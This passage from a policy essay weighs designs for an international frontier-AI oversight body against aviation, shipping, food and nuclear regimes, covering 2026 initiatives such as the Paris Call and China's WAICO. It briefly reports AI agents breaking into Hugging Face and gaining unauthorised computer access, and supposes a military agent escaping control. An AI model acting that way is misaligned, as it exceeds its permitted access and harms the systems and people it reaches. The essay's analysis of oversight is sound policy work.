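Trager and colleagues support their approach with the example of shipping, where writing enforcement into national law has worked well in some areas. But a port loses little by turning away a dangerous ship, because another ship can carry the cargo. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but governments may accept such penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

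### Other designs

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues identified jobs that need doing, such as setting standards or spreading access to AI, and grouped them into four possible bodies. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. One body, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, resembles the IAIO because it would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The table below lists the other three, the common label that Wasi and colleagues proposed, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

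| Design | Older model | Best argument | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | ICAO, IMO and FATF | Developers' secrets stay with their own government | It has little hold on a leading country that leaves |
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel | Governments that disagree about the risks can't agree on rules | The science is thin, and politics may distort the findings |
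| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Countries without AI companies get a reason to take part | A model that is useful to a hospital may also help someone build a weapon |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva | Safety researchers could share computing power too expensive for most universities | It needs access to companies' models and may take safety staff away from them |
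| Common label | ISO standards | One set of measurements can serve countries with different laws | No country has to act on the label |
| International inspectorate | IAEA | Inspectors can catch a government that lies | The leading countries may not let them in |

Some of these designs do different jobs, so they are not all rivals. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which resembles the first of Ho and colleagues' bodies. The panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A panel like this can tell governments that a model is dangerous, but neither it nor a shared laboratory could stop the model's release.

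A body with regulatory power would have to choose between certifying national regulators and sending international inspectors to the developers. Inspectors would be better at finding a secret project that the national regulator was helping to hide, but they could also expose commercial and military secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology.

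The IAEA has two weaknesses as a precedent for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors can measure uranium, but a copied AI model may leave no physical trace. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily and choose which facilities to offer. An AI inspectorate would need to impose mandatory inspections mainly on the most advanced countries, because they would have the most dangerous models.

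### The September call and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 original signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

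The signatories wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reached certain capabilities.

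Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list, and that the appeal binds nobody, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal's text leaves open whether the organisation would send its own inspectors or check national ones, since either could "enable verification".

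Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI's risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that Europe and the United States could enforce their existing laws now and threaten executives with prison. Judging by shipping, he is right about the delay. But governments can enforce their laws while they negotiate, and European law gives little protection to people in countries that have no AI rules.

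France held its own meeting on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September appeal among earlier efforts and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers promised to disclose known risks and have ways of shutting models down.

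Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that France's announcement contained neither a timetable nor penalties. Stanciuc writes that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. The Call may still be useful as a first draft of binding duties, as some IMO guidance was, but there is no AI treaty to attach it to.

Britain, which plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, took part in the Paris meeting. Three days later, it signed a statement with Norway about making international AI governance more compatible. The statement creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

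### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the Western governments in one respect, by founding an organisation. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no G7 or EU country.

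Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council for the BRICS countries, describes the agreement in a newspaper commentary (Сытник, *Интеллектуальное большинство*). Any state may join. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. Like the IAIO, WAICO would deal only with civilian AI. It would help members coordinate technical standards, train specialists and run joint projects. Members would settle disputes by consultation.

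Sytnik points out that equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai, and China keeps the official copy of the treaty and the record of who has joined. WAICO has a council and a secretariat but no standing group of independent experts like ICAO's Air Navigation Commission. It can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on how much one donor gives, so a rich member could pay for most of the work without needing extra votes.

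By 12 August, China counted 38 founding states, but many had not completed ratification. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia.

WAICO so far looks more like a development agency than a safety regulator. Nothing in Sytnik's account suggests that it could refuse a member's products or inspect that member's regulators. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* warns against dismissing it as theatre and argues that it can shape how the world uses AI without those powers. That is plausible, since a country that gets its models, training and technical standards through WAICO may later find it easier to adopt Chinese rules than American ones.

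### Washington and Beijing

Under President Trump, the United States has opposed a strong international body. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The accord Trump signed with six companies a year later is voluntary and domestic.

The American government has built its own international group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. Kazakhstan joined it in June 2026, joined WAICO the next month, and signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both Pax Silica and WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. If Washington acted on the warning, a country could lose access to chips for belonging to WAICO, even if its AI oversight was excellent.

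The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in late September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, and the United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States is unlikely to accept, because it wants its allies to stay out of WAICO.

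Through dialogue, two governments could still reach useful agreements, for instance on which incidents to report to each other, without setting up an organisation or accepting foreign inspectors. However, unlike countries negotiating air routes, they have no common safety treaty to build on.

### What the developers want

Some of the leading developers have been more open than their governments to an international authority. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA. This body would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies released them. That October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the world should start with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that an equivalent of the IAEA might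 one day audit AI systems.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes outside evaluators in each company first, then coordination among developers on how fast to proceed, and finally global cooperation. This order is realistic because companies can start the first step without waiting for governments. It also postpones the international step, which would bind his foreign competitors.

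These statements have some value, but the companies risk little by making them. A developer can safely endorse an international inspectorate while its own government refuses to create one. It would be more telling if the companies lobbied Washington for a specific treaty with duties they would rather not have. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development in September, according to The Straits Times, and each has an obvious interest in the others slowing down too.

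### Are conditions right for an AI body?

Events are putting more pressure on governments to reach an agreement than they were a year ago. Stubb and Støre launched their appeal, which mentions AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real computers, ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the signatories only asked governments to explore an institution, whereas the delegates who met after the Titanic sank wrote a detailed treaty.

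The commercial motive is also stronger. Developers that sign the Paris Call and support a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" presumably expect conflicting national rules to become expensive. They still need common rules much less than food exporters or airlines did.

The Paris Call lists common standards and evaluation methods among the things its supporters still have to create. Without agreement on these, an IAIO founded today could not tell a regulator which test results should stop a release.

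Governments are also struggling to separate AI safety from competition for markets, which the delegates at Chicago managed to do for aviation. WAICO combines safety with access to technology, and Pax Silica treats the supply of chips as a matter of national security. A shared format for incident reports might avoid these disputes, but certification would not if losing a certificate meant losing access to chips.

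The biggest gap is that the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, do not belong to a common AI organisation. They have so far committed only to talks, whereas the United States and Britain both joined ICAO despite their quarrel over air routes.

A smaller body is therefore more likely in the next few years than a universal one. The countries behind the September appeal could found it, perhaps with France and Britain, and begin by assessing each other's regulators. But most of them, like Belmar, buy frontier models rather than build them. Their leverage is the European market and the Dutch chipmaking machines. The United States would have little to fear from losing a certificate unless these countries were willing to use both against an American developer.

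## Where frontier AI differs from aircraft, ships and food

Aircraft, ships and food are physical goods that change slowly and visibly cross borders, and nearly every country has some of its own to protect. Frontier AI changes faster than international rules do, and developers can train and use a model without showing it to outsiders. A few companies in two countries build most of the leading models, and armies use them too. The worst outcomes people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody has statistics on them.

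Critics raise some of the same objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because we learn something by finding out that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. This is a good reason to study older regimes, but it doesn't justify copying them.

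### How long a rule takes

ICAO usually takes two years to get from first proposal to adoption of a standard, and then often gives airlines more time to comply. For example, the standard on tracking airliners that followed the loss of Flight MH370 began to apply three years after the Council adopted it.

IMO rules take years to draft, then usually another 18 to 24 months after adoption to enter into force, and sometimes longer. According to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*, amendments adopted in December 2024 on the design and fire safety of ships that run on gas or other low-flashpoint fuels should take effect in January 2028.

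The Codex Alimentarius Commission says only that its texts can take several years to develop. They are voluntary, so they have no date of entry into force. Codex has an accelerated procedure with five steps and one round of comments. According to Codex Alimentarius' *How does Codex elaborate standards?*, the Commission must first consider whether new scientific information is likely to appear soon. New information about AI is always likely to appear soon, so the accelerated procedure would be hard to justify for AI, even though AI needs it most.

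### IMO's code for autonomous ships

IMO has already had to write rules for ships that computers or people ashore can control. It began by checking which of its treaties assume that a ship has a crew on board. The law firm Haynes Boone's article *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (2022) dates the start of this work to 2017, while the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives 2018. The later dates below come mainly from IMO's *Autonomous shipping* and its committee reports.

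| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 or 2018 | IMO starts checking its treaties |
| June 2019 | It approves interim guidelines for trials |
| May 2021 | It finishes checking the safety treaties |
| Spring 2022 | It plans a voluntary code for late 2024 and a mandatory one in force by January 2028 |
| December 2024 | A revised plan puts the voluntary code in May 2026 and the mandatory one in January 2032 |
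| May 2026 | It adopts the voluntary code, with effect from 1 July |
| 2028 | Planned start of work on the mandatory code |
| By July 2030 | Planned adoption of the mandatory code |
| January 2032 | Planned entry into force |

If IMO keeps to this plan, the binding rules will take effect 14 or 15 years after the work began, but they may come later. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The dates are four years apart because IMO normally lets SOLAS amendments take effect only once every four years, so that shipowners don't have to keep adapting. Missing the 2030 deadline by a month could therefore delay the rules by four years.

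The voluntary code covers cargo ships. Governments are supposed to try it out and report what they learn during an "experience-building phase", and the mandatory code will draw on the results. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss how this phase should work, so the committee asked for proposals for its December 2026 session.

Many of the hard questions in the IMO's talks on autonomous ships were about people rather than technology. Delegates had to decide who counts as the master of a ship with nobody on board. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. Some delegations wanted clearer rules on whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for trials. The Cook Islands asked what would happen to the many seafarers, particularly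 from developing countries, who might lose their jobs. An AI treaty would raise similar questions about responsibility, jurisdiction and work, which better tests wouldn't settle.

The timeline makes IMO look somewhat slower than it has to be. Few crewless ships exist, and governments could already allow trials under the 2019 guidelines, so there was little reason to hurry. The attacks of September 2001 frightened governments, and the port security code that followed came into force within nineteen months of its adoption. National regulators can also act before any international rule changes, as China did when it grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash.

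### Nine doublings in three years

Three years is a fairly optimistic estimate of how long a binding international rule takes to go from proposal to entry into force. For comparison, the nonprofit METR measures AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Anthropic estimates that this length has recently been doubling roughly every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute gets a similar figure using a stricter version, in which the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time.

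If the length of the tasks that the best AI models can do doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years. If the best model could do a one-hour task when a government proposed a rule, and the rule took effect three years later, the best model by then could do a 512-hour task, which is about three months of full-time work.

The factor of 512 depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 give about seven months, which would mean a factor of about 35 over three years. Its January 2026 table gives 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean a factor of about 5,000. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and one of Anthropic's models had reached that level by spring 2026. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

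The tasks mostly involve software and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. A model that fails half the time may also be of little use to someone who can't tell when it has failed. So a factor of 512 doesn't mean models would be 512 times as useful or as dangerous. But even with a factor of 35, a rule whose first draft listed particular tests would probably list the wrong ones by the time it became binding.

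### Setting goals instead of methods

The usual remedy is a performance-based standard, which sets the required result and leaves the method open. For example, American and European regulators require the maker of a large airliner to show that everyone can leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using only half of the exits. The rule has remained in use through decades of new cabin designs because it sets few requirements for the design itself.

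IMO calls such rules "goal-based". The code for autonomous ships has prescriptive rules in its first two parts and goals in the third. IMO has more experience setting goals for the hulls of large tankers and bulk carriers, which must last 25 years in North Atlantic conditions. Classification societies write the detailed rules for meeting that goal, and IMO's auditors check those rules.

A classification society can improve its rules at any time, but IMO may not audit the improvement until years later. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 105th Session* records that IMO put all 13 approved societies on the same three-year audit cycle in 2022. That year's audit covered rule changes from 2019 to 2021 and faults still outstanding from the 2019 audit.

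Goals can also mean different things in different countries. In May 2026, IMO's members discussed gas carriers that burn new fuels such as methanol and hydrogen. Some delegations liked having each government approve designs under IMO's voluntary guidelines, because this could work for fuels that nobody uses yet. Others replied that governments would interpret the guidelines differently, and that the guidelines' effect would depend entirely on how rigorously each government applied them. IMO also records a suggestion to agree on a minimum set of safety objectives, which could keep some consistency without prescribing a design.

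A treaty could require that an AI model not give a novice the help needed to make a biological weapon. This goal would make as much sense in 2032 as it does today. But the tests for it would have to change every few months, so the treaty would need to let a technical body replace them without a new vote by governments.

Performance-based standards deal fairly well with the problem of treaty text going out of date. But they rely more heavily on tests, and AI evaluators have no test as dependable as timing the evacuation of an airliner.

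### Models that never reach a border

Officials can inspect an airliner or a ship when it arrives, but a developer can train a model inside its own data centre and use it there for months before any customer sees it.

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal model of this kind. Inspectors who checked only the models offered to foreign customers would never have seen it.

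Ships are less visible than they seem, however, and governments have worked to make them easier to track. IMO requires most large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio, and to report their position to their flag state through a separate long-range system. According to IMO, its safety committee approved amendments in May 2026 that would give coastal states these long-range reports free of charge, and is due to consider adopting them in December. The committee also adopted rules allowing a newer radio system that can authenticate messages, because crews can fake the current system's signals. Those rules should take effect in January 2028.

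Something similar might work for the chips that developers use to train AI. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip. Large training runs need thousands of these chips and a great deal of electricity, so a government could probably find the buildings that house them. It would be harder to find out what the chips were being used for, because a data centre that is training a dangerous model may look from outside much like one that is answering customers' questions. A register would also be of little help in finding a stolen copy of a model running on a few rented machines.

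Food is the better comparison here. A border inspector can't tell from a piece of beef whether the slaughterhouse was clean, so importing countries' auditors also visit a sample of slaughterhouses abroad. An AI regulator could likewise check a developer's training records and internal use on site. But a meat exporter lets auditors in because it wants to sell its product. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use isn't yet selling it, so the threat of losing market access gives it less reason to admit inspectors.

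### A few developers in two countries

Nearly every government has airlines that want to fly abroad and citizens who board foreign aircraft, so it has reason to follow common rules and to expect others to follow them. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so most other countries would be asking for protection from foreign models without having any of their own to offer for inspection.

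Like frontier AI, the production of large airliners and merchant ships is concentrated in a few companies or countries. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and shipyards in China, South Korea and Japan build more than 90% of new merchant tonnage. In practice, American and European regulators do most of the detailed work of certifying a new airliner, and many other countries rely heavily on their certificates. This avoids much duplicated work, but it also meant that airlines around the world depended on the FAA's understanding of the 737 MAX.

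Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies, which makes it easier to supervise. Inspectors could cover most frontier models by watching perhaps a dozen companies, whereas a food authority may have to oversee thousands of farms and factories. Fewer governments would also have to agree for an arrangement to have any effect.

Getting the United States and China to agree is harder, because a treaty on frontier AI that lacked either country would fail to achieve much of its purpose. ICAO, by contrast, could carry on if a small country left. American and European regulators trust each other's work after decades of cooperation between allies, but the United States and China are rivals, and each sees AI as a source of military and economic power.

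The nuclear precedent is discouraging on this point. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred that no other country get nuclear weapons.

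If that argument is right, Washington and Beijing are more likely to agree on AI once neither expects to win outright, and an agreement that froze an American lead would probably fail. But rivals can both want to keep AI weapons tools away from terrorists without settling who is ahead.

The number of developers may also grow. Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the knowledge needed to build frontier systems was spreading, and that many more countries could use such systems than could build them. They suggest starting with a small founding group, which could help wider negotiations because states that held out would know the others could go ahead without them. Waiting for broad agreement would give more countries a voice, but by then there might be many more developers to inspect.

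### Military AI

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes "state aircraft", including those used by the military, customs and police. SOLAS doesn't apply to warships or troopships. MARPOL also exempts warships, but asks governments to make them follow its rules as far as is reasonable and practicable. Governments would hardly have accepted these treaties if foreign officials could inspect their bombers and submarines.

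Trager and colleagues defend a similar exemption for military AI. They expect serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, because private companies do most frontier development, and they think military arms control would take much longer. Governments could also use civilian rules to test methods they might later apply to their armed forces.

But they define civilian AI in two different ways. First they define it as everything except AI built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Elsewhere they say that whether AI is civilian depends on how people use it. If a company trains a model for the public and an army then uses it to plan cyberattacks, the model is civilian under the first definition, but the army's use of it is not civilian under the second.

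In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell models to hospitals and schools. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems only if their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, so a company can't escape the Act for a public product by also selling it to an army.

A full military exemption for AI would leave at least three things outside the rules: models that a defence ministry trains itself, changes that an army or intelligence agency makes to a commercial model, and accidents during secret use. Such accidents could affect civilians directly. For example, an agent built by a military agency to attack a foreign network might spread to a hospital's computers, and nobody would have to report it.

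Military exemptions have caused safety problems in the air as well. In January 2025 an American army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through a system that most aircraft there must use but military flights were allowed to leave off. To limit such dangers, the Chicago Convention requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for military and other state aircraft. An AI treaty could impose a similar duty, for instance to contain military AI agents and warn other governments if one escaped control, without requiring governments to let anyone inspect their weapons.

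A narrower exemption would keep the training of all commercial models under civilian rules and exempt only what armed forces did with them afterwards. The rules would still not cover a secret government project, but they would probably cover most of the training that matters, because governments currently buy frontier models from companies.

### Rare disasters and deliberate misuse

Airlines flew 38 million scheduled flights on larger aeroplanes in 2025 and had 85 accidents, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. That is about 2.2 per million flights, down from 2.6 the year before. ICAO also sorts accidents by type, and five types, including loss of control and collision, accounted for more than half of the fatal ones. Regulators can use figures like these to see which problem to work on first and whether safety is improving.

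AI has no comparable accident rate. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) uses the OECD's monitor to count about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. But AI use and attention to AI also grew enormously in those years. The monitor doesn't count uses of AI without trouble, so these figures can't show whether AI became riskier to use. They also combine privacy violations with security failures, and are of almost no help in judging the risk of a catastrophe.

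The rarer an accident is, the more accident-free experience a regulator needs to show that it is rare. If an event has a probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of *n* occasions without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So to be 95 per cent confident that a type of accident happens on fewer than one flight in a million, a regulator needs about three million flights without one, which airlines complete in a month. To be equally confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below one in a thousand a year, a regulator would need about 3,000 years without one.

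Aviation regulators face the same problem with the rarest failures and don't wait for statistics. They generally require that any fault capable of destroying an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If the average flight lasts two hours, the world's airlines would take about 13 years to fly that many hours. Manufacturers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it in any given hour is one in a billion.

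The 737 MAX showed how much such a calculation depends on its assumptions. This calculation isn't really possible for AI. A developer may have several safeguards, but nobody knows how often each one fails, and a single prompt may defeat all of them.

Deliberate attacks are harder still to guard against, because attackers change their methods when the defences change. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize more than 130 American aircraft. The United States began screening all passengers in 1973, ICAO adopted its security Annex in 1974, and American hijackings fell sharply. That experience was of little help on 11 September 2001, because airlines had taught crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted to negotiate. The hijackers that day wanted to use the aircraft as weapons.

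ICAO required reinforced cockpit doors on large passenger aircraft from November 2003. The doors protect against attackers in the cabin, but they can also help an attacker in the cockpit. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used one to lock the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

Still, governments regulate these risks without an accident rate. They require the assessments and plans in the port security code, and they set one of three security levels according to the current threat. They can also stage attacks to measure how often security fails. In 2015 ABC News reported that American undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96 per cent.

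AI developers run similar tests when they pay people to try to get dangerous help from a model. Airport screening was plainly bad, yet no wave of hijackings followed, because few people try to hijack aircraft and screening is only one obstacle. This suggests that a high failure rate for an AI safeguard would show that safety depended on something else, such as the difficulty of obtaining a pathogen, but wouldn't by itself show that a disaster was likely. A regulator would then need to find out whether more capable models were removing that other obstacle too.

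Security audits also need more secrecy than safety audits. ICAO has audited countries' aviation security since 2002, but it doesn't publish each country's results as it does for safety, because an attacker could use them to choose an airport. Publishing the details of how testers got past a model's safeguards would carry the same risk. An AI auditor could publish the fact that a developer had failed and the deadline for fixing the fault, but give the details only to the regulator and to other developers with the same weakness.
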